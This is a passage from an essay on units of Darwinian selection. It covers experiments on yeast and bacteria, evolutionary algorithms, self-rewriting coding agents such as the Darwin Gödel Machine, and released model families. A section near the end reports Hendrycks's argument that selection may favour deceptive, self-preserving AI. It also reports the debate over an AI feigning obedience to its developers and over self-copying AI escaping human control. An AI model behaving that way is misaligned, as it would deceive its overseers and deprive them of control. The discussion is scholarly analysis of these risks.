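Experimenters can get better evidence by altering a population and watching what evolves. For *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023), Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues engineered two kinds of yeast from the same single-celled ancestor. In "snowflake" yeast, new cells stay attached to their parents, so each cluster is a clone, and clusters multiply by breaking apart. "Floc" yeast cells are sticky and clump with whatever cells are nearby.

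The researchers kept 20 populations of each kind for 24 weeks. Each day, the yeast grew for 24 hours and then stood in a tube for five minutes, and only the yeast that sank to the bottom started the next day's culture. Growth favors cells that divide quickly, while settling favors large clusters. At the end, they had the evolved yeast compete with its ancestor in each phase.

| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
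|---|---|---|
| Settling speed when alone | 30% faster | 12 times as fast |
| Advantage over ancestor during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over ancestor during settling | 28% | 3%, which could be chance |

Floc yeast sank much faster than before but gained almost no competitive advantage from it, because its clusters also carried ancestral cells to the bottom. Pentz and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale where 0 means that cells join clusters at random and 1 means that every cluster contains only one type. Floc yeast averaged 0.06, while snowflake yeast scores 1. Selection among clusters can change a population only if the clusters differ genetically, and floc clusters differed very little.

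This experiment is causal evidence that the way groups form affects which level adapts. It supports a link between high B (bottleneck) and adaptation at the group level, since each snowflake cluster traces back to one cell. But snowflake clusters also have parent clusters, whereas clumps form anew from cells of many origins, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the bottleneck alone.

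Clonal clusters also have a disadvantage. Suppose a mutation arises at the start of the growth phase and its carriers multiply to 100 cells. If each is in a different cluster and 1% of clusters survive settling, the chance of losing the mutation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or a little over a third. If clusters are clones of 50 cells, the 100 mutants fill two clusters, and the chance of losing the mutation is 0.99², or 98%. In one of Pentz and colleagues' simulations, clonal populations lost 88% of mutations that greatly improved a cluster's chance of survival, but the mutations that survived the first rounds spread rapidly. A narrow bottleneck therefore makes selection among groups more effective but makes a new variant less likely to survive the first rounds.

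Neither kind of yeast became very complex in 24 weeks. In a longer experiment, 600 rounds of selection produced snowflake clusters 20,000 times as large as their ancestors and 10,000 times as tough. This was partly because the cells packed less densely, the bonds between them grew larger and stronger, and the branches became entangled, so that breaking a cluster meant breaking many bonds. By Germain's standard, this is a complex adaptation of the cluster. Kai Tong and colleagues reported another contributing change in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025). Within 50 days, yeast that started with two sets of chromosomes had evolved four. The extra sets made the cells larger and longer and the clusters bigger, and they persisted for the next 950 days.

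However, size alone would be a poor measure of adaptation. Pentz and colleagues note that floc can form visible clumps just by becoming stickier, so comparing sizes could make the yeast with the lower scores look better adapted.

A bottleneck can evolve quickly. Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle in Chlamydomonas*, selected a single-celled alga for group living. The alga evolved clusters that develop from single cells, although the species had no multicellular ancestors. Features that score high on Godfrey-Smith's scales can therefore be early results of selection on groups as well as conditions for it.

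### A germ-like stage in bacteria

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, kept the bottleneck constant and varied which cells carried a group into the next generation. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in still broth, mutants arise that produce glue. Their cells stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Smooth cells then arise within the mat. They share the oxygen without using resources to make glue, multiply, and eventually cause the mat to collapse.

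In one treatment, these cheats served as a kind of germ line. After six days, a mat had to be intact and contain smooth cells. The experimenters moved only the smooth cells to fresh broth, where they had three days to produce new glue-making mutants. One colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat. In the other treatment, the experimenters discarded the smooth cells and moved glue-making cells at both steps. Every mat in both treatments descended from a single cell, but only the first treatment separated the cells that held a mat together from those that could lead to a new one.

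Each treatment had 15 populations of eight lines, and whenever a line failed, a copy of a surviving line from the same population replaced it. After ten generations, lines in both treatments had become better at leaving new mats. The number of cells in a mat fell in the treatment with the germ-like stage and rose in the one without it, where better growth by individual cells was enough to explain the improvement.

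Lines with the germ-like stage had improved by switching more reliably between the two forms. In the most successful line, the switch was a row of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls glue production. Adding an eighth letter by mistake turned production off, and losing it turned production back on. A mutation in another gene, *mutS*, made such mistakes common. When the experimenters reversed that mutation, switching became slower and less reliable. The switch also depended on earlier mutations that had closed off other genetic routes to making glue. The switch arose in one line and spread to all eight in its population. This is the cumulative process that Godfrey-Smith associates with paradigm populations, occurring here among lines of mats.

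The *mutS* mutation also shows that the scores of two levels can move in opposite directions. It made DNA copying less accurate, which lowered H for the cells, but it also made mats produce new mats of the same kind more reliably, which raised H for the lines.

The experiment is the most direct test of G, though imperfect. A line with the germ-like stage died out if it failed to switch, so that treatment selected directly for switching, while the other did not. The experiment shows that reproductive specialization can turn selection towards traits of the whole life cycle, but not that it speeds up adaptation in general. "Cell fitness" here means the number of cells in a mat after six days. A cell whose descendants never switch has none left after the full nine-day cycle, so fewer cells at six days need not mean less long-term success.

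### When a group trait is more heritable than a cell trait

Selection among groups has lasting effects only if groups pass on their traits. Bourrat (2019) points out that researchers have studied shifts in selection from one level to another much more than shifts in heritability. Many biologists assumed that new groups would have low heritability until further evolution raised it.

Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, show that this need not be so. They model several clones, each consisting of many groups with the same number of cells. A group's trait is the average or sum of its cells' traits. Let *g* be the variance between clones, *e* the variance between the averages of groups in the same clone, and *c* the variance between cells in the same group. If heritability is the share of variance that comes from genetic differences, then

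cell heritability = *g* / (*g* + *e* + *c*)

group heritability = *g* / (*g* + *e*)

The group trait is therefore never less heritable than the cell trait, and it is more heritable whenever cells in the same group differ. For example, if the genetic variance is 1 and random accidents of development add a variance of 1 to each cell, the heritability of the cell trait is 1/2. In a group of 32 cells, the accidents mostly average out, leaving a variance of only 1/32 between groups of the same clone. The heritability of the group trait is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/32), or about 0.97.

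Chance effects that a whole group shares do not average out across its cells. If some groups live in richer water than others, and this adds a variance of 1 between groups, heritability falls to 0.33 for cells and 0.49 for groups. Differences in the number of cells can remove the groups' advantage altogether. When the standard deviation in cell number was a quarter of the mean, the group trait's heritability was only about 55% of the cell trait's. For more complicated traits, such as swimming speed, groups could also have lower heritability than cells if the groups' environments varied enough.

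Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, tested the idea in snowflake yeast. They engineered four types whose cells ranged from nearly round to about twice as long as wide. Longer cells pack less tightly, so clusters grow larger before they break. The researchers then used their measurements to simulate populations that mixed three types in different proportions. In nearly every mixture, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, although the mutations acted directly only on the cells. In an earlier study, *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, cluster size at reproduction had a heritability of 0.84, compared with an average between 0.35 and 0.47 for five traits of a water flea.

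Michod's *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* gives later evolution a larger role. In his models, germ lines and the policing of cells evolve and make group fitness more heritable. The two accounts are compatible because Michod's models include mutation and selection among cells as a group grows, while Herron and colleagues assume both are negligible. Their assumption suits small, young clusters better than large bodies, whose cells have had many more divisions in which to diverge.

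Heredity can also fail for reasons unrelated to cells or genes. In *Conditions for Darwinian evolution in compartmentalized autocatalytic reaction networks*, Matsubara, Ameta and colleagues (2022) model droplets containing two chemicals, each of which helps make more of itself from the same food. A droplet dominated by one chemical can produce offspring dominated by the same one. But both chemicals also form slowly without help, in a background reaction that favours neither. If droplets grow too much before dividing, their contents become so dilute that the background reaction dominates. Every droplet then ends up with the same mixture, and selection has no inherited differences to act on. For one set of values (*κ* = 8 for the assisted reaction, *ε* = 0.5 for the background reaction and a total concentration of 1), the model's approximate formula puts the limit at about fourfold growth between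 divisions.

### Groups that owe their reproduction to their surroundings

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the mats depended on outside help to move to fresh broth and to replace failed lines. Hammerschmidt and colleagues first ran the life cycle without replacing failed lines, and all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation. When surviving lines could replace failed ones, every population still had viable lines after ten generations. Mutations that disrupt a life cycle are much more common than mutations that improve it, so a line that could only persist was likely to fail eventually. These results support Godfrey-Smith's view that reproduction achieves more than persistence, even when reproduction depends on outside help.

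Natural surroundings could provide similar help. Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey call this ecological scaffolding in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2020). In their model, cells live in separate patches of food and disperse to new patches from time to time. In an invented example, a fast-growing cell has 1,000 descendants in its patch on day 3, but they exhaust the food and only 10 remain on day 10. A slow-growing cell has 50 descendants on day 3 and 300 on day 10. The fast type sends out 20 times as many cells as the slow type if dispersal happens on day 3, but the slow type sends out 30 times as many as the fast type if it happens on day 10.

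This works without glue or a germ line because the patch separates its cells from other groups, dispersal lets the group produce new groups, and a single founder makes each new group resemble the old one. If several cells founded each patch, fast growers could use up the food before slow growers benefited from their restraint. Black, Bourrat and Rainey also find that, in their model, a narrow bottleneck in which single cells found new patches favours a reproductive division of labour when dispersal is infrequent enough.

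*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues, 2020) models droplets containing two species of microbe, red and blue. An experimenter repeatedly discards the droplets furthest from an even mixture and uses others to start new ones. At first, a well-mixed droplet often has badly mixed offspring. Over many rounds, the microbes' effects on each other evolve until droplets that start uneven reach an even mixture. Selection among droplets thus improves heredity between parent and offspring droplets. Engineers impose a similar structure when they breed whole teams of robots.

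Scores for such groups depend on both the groups and whatever supports them. Moving the cells from separate patches into one large pool would at once lower the groups' B and their fidelity of heredity, without changing the cells themselves. An experimenter can therefore test how much of the support's role a group has taken over by removing the support and seeing whether the group still reproduces.

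### Which scores have causal support

The evidence is strongest for B and G. Pentz and colleagues changed how groups form, Hammerschmidt and colleagues changed which cells could lead to new groups, and both changes affected whether cells or groups adapted. Neither experiment completely isolated one score. The *Pseudomonas* lines without a germ-like stage also show that a one-cell bottleneck alone does not guarantee adaptations beyond better cell growth.

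Theory strongly supports H, since the response to selection is proportional to heritability. But the yeast studies measured how heritable cluster traits are, without varying heritability to see whether more complex adaptations evolved. The evidence for V is mixed. More frequent mutation helped the most successful *Pseudomonas* line, but through one particular switch. Varied tumours tend to be more dangerous, but more advanced tumours have also had longer to diversify.

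I, α, C and S have no comparable support, because none of these experiments varied them separately and Germain's ratings for cancer are judgements. S may be the easiest to test. An experimenter could choose some of the surviving yeast clusters by settling speed and the rest at random, and vary the random share across populations. Adaptation should be slower where the random share is larger. It is unclear from theory whether clusters as tough as those in the 600-round experiment would still evolve, only later, or whether a large enough random share would prevent them from evolving at all.

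## Machine learning systems that keep a population

Evolutionary algorithms copy candidates, vary the copies and select among them, so Godfrey-Smith's criteria apply to them literally. Every candidate is a scaffolded reproducer, because the computer does the copying and passes on only structure. His reproduction scores cover only collective reproducers, so the comparison rests mainly on H, V, α, C and S. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich 2024) places AI development as a whole on some of his dimensions and adds others. The engineers who built the systems described below do not use his scheme. The ratings below are new and based on applying his definitions to the engineers' descriptions, so they distinguish only high, intermediate and low.

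### Single rules, rule sets and neurons

The oldest examples show most simply what changes when a designer selects parts instead of wholes. Classifier systems, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan in the 1970s, control behaviour with many rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". In the "Michigan" design, the members of the population are single rules. Each rule has a strength that rises when its actions succeed, and strong rules leave more copies. In the "Pittsburgh" design, which Stephen Smith introduced at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980, each member is a complete set of rules. The computer tests one set at a time and copies the better sets.

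Suppose a simulated robot gets food by opening a door and walking through it, and a different rule controls each step. If the program rewards only the walking rule, because it reaches the food, the door-opening rule gets no reward and dies out. The walking rule then gets no reward either. Holland's remedy, the "bucket brigade", made each rule pass part of its reward to the rules that had acted just before it. The door-opening rule can then survive, but its reward still depends on whether the population contains a good walking rule, so its S is low. A set that contains both rules gets the food without help from other sets, so its S is higher. A weakness of the Pittsburgh design, however, is that a useless rule can spread because it belongs to a good set.

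In the 1990s, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen applied selection to a population of neurons, the parts of a neural network. Each neuron was a small calculation that combines several numbers into one, with its own connections and weights. The computer repeatedly assembled randomly chosen neurons into a network and tested it on a task such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A neuron's score was the average score of the networks that had included it.

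A simple model shows how much S falls when partners affect the reward. Suppose a network's score is the sum of the contributions of *n* neurons, and these contributions vary equally and independently. If a neuron joins *k* networks, with new partners each time, the share of the variance in its average reward that comes from its own contribution is

*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1)

With ten neurons in a network, a neuron's own contribution accounts for 10% of the variance after one test, 50% after nine and 90% after 81. A designer can therefore raise S without changing the neurons, by testing each one in more networks.

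This works only if a neuron contributes the same amount regardless of its partners. If it is useful only with one particular partner, tests with random partners will mostly miss its value. Moriarty and Miikkulainen later added a second population of "blueprints", which list neurons to combine into a network. Selection among blueprints could then preserve good combinations while selection among neurons continued.

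### Robot teams under two kinds of selection

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied the level of selection. They simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two robots. A small neural network controlled each robot, and a 256-bit genome specified the network's 32 weights.

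The ten robots in a team either all had the same genome (uniform teams) or each had their own (mixed teams). The researchers chose parents either by individual score or by the team's total score. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks, with 100 teams per population and 300 generations per run.

| Task | Who earns the points | Mixed teams: individual against team selection | Uniform against mixed teams |
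|---|---|---|---|
| Six small tokens | The robot that moves the token | Individual selection gave better teams (*p* < 0.002) | Mixed teams with individual selection did best |
| Four large tokens | Every team member, whether or not it helped | No significant difference (*p* = 0.37) | Uniform teams did better, by up to 70% |
| Six small and four large | As above for each kind of token | No significant difference in team score (*p* = 0.49), but different behaviour | Uniform teams did better |

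The mixed teams' advantage on the first task did not come from the level of selection alone. A population of mixed teams contains ten times as many different genomes, but each one is tested less often. When Waibel and colleagues equalized the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, mixed teams with individual selection did about as well as uniform teams.

In uniform teams, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task (*p* = 0.34, 0.84 and 0.31). The program chose parents with a probability proportional to their score, so if a team earned 6 of the population's 300 points, its genome had a 2% chance of selection whether the program picked the team or one of its members. Under a different rule, the two methods could give different results. If one robot in a team of clones earned 10 points by luck and the rest earned none, its genome would do well if the program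 selected the best individuals but badly if it selected the best teams. Waibel and colleagues tried keeping only the top 30%, but still found no significant difference.

Uniform teams resemble the insect nests with a single mother, for which Sober accepted that two descriptions state the same facts. All the genetic variation lies between teams, so selection within teams has nothing to act on. Each new team also starts from one genome, the equivalent of a one-cell bottleneck.

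Team selection worked badly in mixed teams. Waibel and colleagues explain that a good genome could belong to a bad team, and Godfrey-Smith's criteria suggest a further reason. The program scored whole teams but drew the parents of each new robot from separately chosen teams. A new team could therefore have up to twenty parent teams and, like an ecological community with many parents, would resemble any one of them only slightly. This gave the teams a low H. The robots had a low S because their success depended on their teammates.

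On the third task, mixed teams under individual selection collected mostly small tokens, while teams in the other three conditions collected mostly large ones. A robot that helped move a large token earned no more for it than teammates who did not help, and they could use the time to collect small tokens for themselves. To test this explanation, the researchers kept individual selection throughout and evolved mixed teams for 300 generations with 5 points for each of the two robots that moved a large token. These teams collected mostly large tokens. The researchers then split the same 10 points equally among all ten members. This change was enough to undo cooperation, and by generation 500 the robots were collecting mostly small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen.

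### Evolving networks and programs

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines selection with gradient descent. Several networks train side by side, each with its own settings, such as the step size. At intervals, the program overwrites a poor performer with the weights and settings of a better one, then slightly alters the copied settings. The designer made the network and its settings reproduce as a single unit. The offspring starts with everything its parent has learned, which does not happen in animals. The method found useful ways to change the settings during training and improved results in games and translation.

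More recent systems evolve programs, and a language model writes the variants. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system of that name. A user supplies a working program, marks the passages that may change and writes a test that returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with other programs that serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
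2. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, often starting with easy tests so that it can drop failures early.
4. It adds promising programs to the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. Tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. It also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres.

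The user chooses the unit of reproduction. A user looking for a geometric arrangement, for example, can evolve the arrangement itself, a function that builds it, or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues report that different choices suit different problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used search programs, so the programs reproduced rather than the mathematical objects the researchers wanted. AlphaEvolve can also use a separate database to evolve instructions for the language model. The programs and instructions then form two populations that adapt to each other.

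Programs in this design compete for places in the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database ranks its programs and deletes some when it is full. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs enter the database, and the system may divide the population into "islands". Programs on separate islands compete less directly, like Sterelny's possums on their two hills.

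### Agents that rewrite themselves

In AlphaEvolve, an outside language model edits programs that usually have nothing to do with editing code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the ability to edit code evolve too. Its population consists of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed while the code around it evolves. That code determines the agent's tools and the order in which it works.

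The search starts with one agent. In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent, which examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the offspring on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements carried over to a different language model: with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

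Two comparisons bear on Godfrey-Smith's categories. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so the evolving agents no longer produced their own offspring, and progress soon slowed. Offspring seem to benefit when their parents are better at making them, although even in the full system the language model and the process that chooses parents are not part of the agent. In the other comparison, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder. With the full archive, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

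The agents compete for births, because each iteration produces one new agent and a birth that goes to one parent is unavailable to the others. α is therefore not low, even though the archive never deletes a working agent and the agents don't compete for survival. In Godfrey-Smith's account, competition helps new traits originate by making successful variants numerous. Here the system can choose the same agent as a parent twenty times, so further improvements can build on it even if only one copy exists.

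The choice of parent also depends on an agent's history. Its chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. Suppose, for example, that its weight in the draw is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 50% and four offspring has a weight of 0.1, and one with a score of 30% and no offspring has a weight of 0.3, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to reproduce next. Penalizing earlier offspring encourages exploration but lowers S.

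| Score | Programs in AlphaEvolve | Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| H | High: most edits leave much of the parent's code unchanged | High for code, lower for performance: one new feature can make an agent much worse |
| V | High: the language model proposes many different changes | Zero at the start, then rising as the archive grows |
| α | High: programs compete for places in a limited database | Fairly high: agents compete for a limited number of births |
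| C | Uneven: one wrong character can stop a program, but many edits make no difference | Uneven: a faulty edit can destroy an agent's ability to edit code |
| S | Fairly high: the score comes mainly from running the program itself | Intermediate: an agent's existing offspring affect its chance of having more |

Because computer code has low continuity, random edits would probably fail to improve these populations. They can still improve because a language model avoids most of the edits that would break a program. None of Godfrey-Smith's five scores measures how well directed the variation is.

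### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An agent that is good at programming other software might be bad at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own test score was a poor predictor of its descendants' later success. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Their estimate is the number of tests the clade has passed divided by the number it has taken.

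Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its two offspring pass 3 and 2. Agent B passes 4, but its offspring pass 6 and 8. A's clade has passed 11 of 30 tests, or 37%, and B's has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, especially when a clade has taken few tests. The machine decides separately when to create an agent and when to test an existing one further.

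The clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term improvement on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used. These correlations are better evidence for the method than its final score, which was two tasks ahead of the closest earlier system. Its best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the best agents from the two earlier systems solved 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50%). However, the search used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later result of 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, but with a different language model, so the gain may not come from a better way of choosing parents.

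Clades in this system grow when one of their agents has offspring, but they do not reproduce. Their record determines which agents become parents. An agent's clade is extrinsic to it, since two identical agents could have descendants of different quality by luck. On a strict reading, scoring by descendants therefore lowers S. But the descendants' results are evidence of the agent's ability to produce good modifications, which is intrinsic and which a direct test of its programming skill does not measure.

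Some newer designs make descent harder to trace. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine material from different branches, so an agent can belong to two clades, neither of which contains the other. It also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents that review code evolve together with agents that write it.

### Families of released models

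No single program selects among the models that developers publish. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many are fine-tuned, meaning that developers made them by training an existing model further. The website records which model each came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, but only two of its 18 immediate offspring had offspring of their own. Some lines on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

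Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' published descriptions, which list properties such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family were more alike than models paired at random, so there is some heredity. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If 10% of traits change at random in each offspring, it differs from its parent in 10% of traits and from its sibling in about 19%. If instead the same 10% of traits change in the same way in every offspring, and another 2% change at random, each differs from its parent in about 12% of traits but from its sibling in only about 4%. The researchers concluded that mutation is fast and directed.

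Licences changed in 15% of the 320,065 recorded cases of descent, and tasks changed in 23%. Licences tended to become less restrictive, and multilingual support tended to narrow to English alone. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market or developers' habits explain these trends.

Such trends do not by themselves show selection. If 100 models with restrictive licences each have two offspring, and developers give 15% of the offspring permissive licences, the share of permissive licences rises from 0 to 15% between generations. In Price's equation, this change appears in the term for differences between parents and offspring. The covariance between trait and reproduction is zero because every parent has the same number of offspring. Showing selection would require checking whether models with permissive licences have more offspring than others.

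The descriptions are also a poor substitute for genes. A developer can change a stated licence without changing the model's weights, and software that fills in descriptions automatically could make siblings look alike. H is therefore intermediate for descriptions and unmeasured for the models' behaviour. V is high. α is probably lower than in AlphaEvolve, because publishing one model does not require deleting another, though developers' time and computing power are limited. S is uncertain because a famous company's model may attract developers for reasons other than its quality.

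The choice of unit also affects how models are grouped into families. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of the Qwen 1.5 model as founders of separate families, because neither was fine-tuned from the other. Someone interested in the inheritance of designs might put both in one family. Merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents, are still rare. If they became common, they could join most of the families into one network.

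### Is selection among AI models Darwinian?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape advanced AI. As Boudry and Friederich present his argument, AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions because they vary, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He argues that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that the circumstances that favour altruism, such as kinship, are unlikely to apply between advanced AI and humans. He also expects competition to push companies and governments to give AI systems more autonomy and adopt whichever ones work best, even if they are deceptive.

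Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions may hold but reply that they are only minimal. They think AI development is far from a paradigm case because developers borrow ideas across lines of descent, make large changes at once and choose both the variants and the winners with some foresight. They compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. This selection satisfies Lewontin's conditions but does not favour selfishness towards people. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI for lethality.

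The family trees partly support this reply. Mutation on Hugging Face is strongly directed, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But mergers are rare, so the recorded lines of descent are less tangled than they suggest, although the records do not track when developers borrow ideas or data.

Their argument also combines two questions that Godfrey-Smith's scheme separates, how Darwinian a population is and which traits selection favours in it. A population of dogs can score high on H, V, α, C and S even when a breeder chooses every mating. The breeder's control affects which traits are favoured, but it need not make the population a marginal case. If the scores were low, selection could do little to build any trait, selfish or obedient. Whether AI becomes selfish therefore depends less on how Darwinian its development is than on which behaviour the selecting people and tests actually reward.

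Hendrycks's case is strongest here, because developers may reward behaviour they do not want. Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests fail to measure safety, self-modification could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made aircraft and nuclear power safer when customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand, but note that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genes. As they also note, breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, so selecting without understanding the mechanism can cause harm.

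A further objection is that an AI could recognize what its developers want and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to be responsible, deception would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems copied themselves without human control and competed for computing power and money. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things.

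### When the designer chooses the level

An engineer who decides whether to select single rules or whole rule sets changes the process of selection. Conventionalism, as biologists and philosophers debate it, concerns how to describe a process that is already going on, so the engineer's freedom to choose does not make the level of selection a convention. Once the program is running, it is a fact that the Michigan design copies single rules and the Pittsburgh design copies sets, just as it is a fact which dogs a breeder has allowed to mate.

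Someone could still describe AlphaEvolve by how common each line of code is in its database, much as a geneticist records gene frequencies. With enough information about which lines occur together, this description would predict the same changes. But the system's copying instructions apply to programs, and none copies a single line and lets it compete with others. Biologists have no such instructions to consult when they ask where a gene begins and ends.

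Even someone with the complete code may be unable to identify a single level of selection, because a program can score one thing and copy another.

| System | What it scores | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan classifier system | Single rules | Single rules |
| Pittsburgh classifier system | Rule sets | Rule sets |
| Moriarty and Miikkulainen's original system | Networks | Neurons |
| Mixed robot teams with team selection | Teams | Genomes of single robots |
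| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Programs |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clades | Single agents |

Where the columns differ, asking for "the" level of selection repeats the confusion that Hull meant to remove by distinguishing replicators from interactors. For Godfrey-Smith, the copied things are the Darwinian individuals, and how the program scores them affects their S. The entries in both columns are matters of fact, but which column to call the "level" is a choice.

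The designer's labels are also unreliable. When every robot in a mixed team received the same points for a large token, the program was nominally selecting individuals, but a robot that helped earned no more from the token than an idle teammate. In uniform teams, a genome had the same chance of reproducing under "individual selection" as under "team selection", though the instructions differed. Finding out what selection can act on requires looking at how candidates vary and how their rewards depend on one another, as well as at the code that picks the parents.

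Designers can also let the copying process change. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its rule for choosing parents, but in Hyperagents, a related system that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes, the agents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Part of the process of reproduction then belongs to the agents, so selection can change it too.

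## One network trained by gradient descent

Most large AI models start as a single network that gradient descent adjusts step by step. No program copies the better candidates and discards the rest, so applying Godfrey-Smith's scores first requires finding something to score. The main candidates are the network's successive states, its individual weights, the subnetworks inside it, and the behaviours it produces while developers train it by reward.

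### States and weights

A training run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions of the network. Each version has exactly one successor, which overwrites it, so only one exists at a time and V (variation) and α (reproductive competition) can't be measured. In Godfrey-Smith's terms this is replacement, as when one body turns into another in metamorphosis, even though the close resemblance between successive versions might suggest a high H. Accounts on which selection can act on things that merely persist don't make the training run a case of selection either, because they still require several things that last for different lengths of time.

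Developers can create a small population by training several networks from different starting weights, then perform one round of selection by keeping the network that does best on a test. This selection explains why they released that network rather than another, but gradient descent explains how the network acquired its abilities.

A single weight resembles one of Queller's one-site populations, except that it has far more than four possible values. But it holds only one of them at a time, so V and α are again empty. Whether training raises or lowers a weight also depends heavily on the other weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and its error for an input of 1 is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 6)². If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 2, the slope for *w*₁ is −16, so training raises *w*₁. If *w*₁ is still 1 but *w*₂ is −2, the slope is +32, so training lowers *w*₁.

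### Competing subnetworks

Groups of weights within a network often do one job together, and researchers call such a group a circuit. A network contains several circuits at once, so they can differ and compete. Suppose two circuits contribute *u* and *v* to an output that should equal 1, and the error is (*u* + *v* − 1)². When both contribute 0, the slope of the error with respect to each is −2. If *u* reaches 0.9 while *v* is still 0, the slope for *v* is only −0.2, so gradient descent then improves the second circuit much more slowly.

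William Merrill, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Aman Shukla observed this kind of competition in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023). They trained small networks to determine whether a few particular digits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones, without indicating which digits mattered. The networks first memorized their training examples and only much later classified new strings correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A large group of neurons determined the outputs before this improvement, but a small group determined them afterwards because its weights had grown quickly while those of the other neurons slowly shrank.

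In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested an explanation for why networks move from memorizing examples to using a general solution. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours circuits that get good results from small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights when it has more examples to store, but a circuit that computes the general rule does not. The researchers therefore predicted that a network would favour memorizing if the training set was small enough. As predicted, networks that had learned the rule lost it when training continued on a much smaller set of examples.

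These experiments support attributing V and α to subnetworks. They don't show reproduction, because the winning circuit grew stronger without producing any new circuits. Circuits also lack clear boundaries. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets, and in a large model one neuron may take part in several jobs. In the pseudonymous essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) reports having once thought of circuits as units of selection that needed only a better definition, but now regards the missing definition as the main problem. The essay's partial solution is to look for things that training strengthens or weakens together and call those circuits. This order is sensible, and Queller followed a similar one when he used competition to identify populations of genes before deciding what their members were.

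### When training by reward gives the replicator equation

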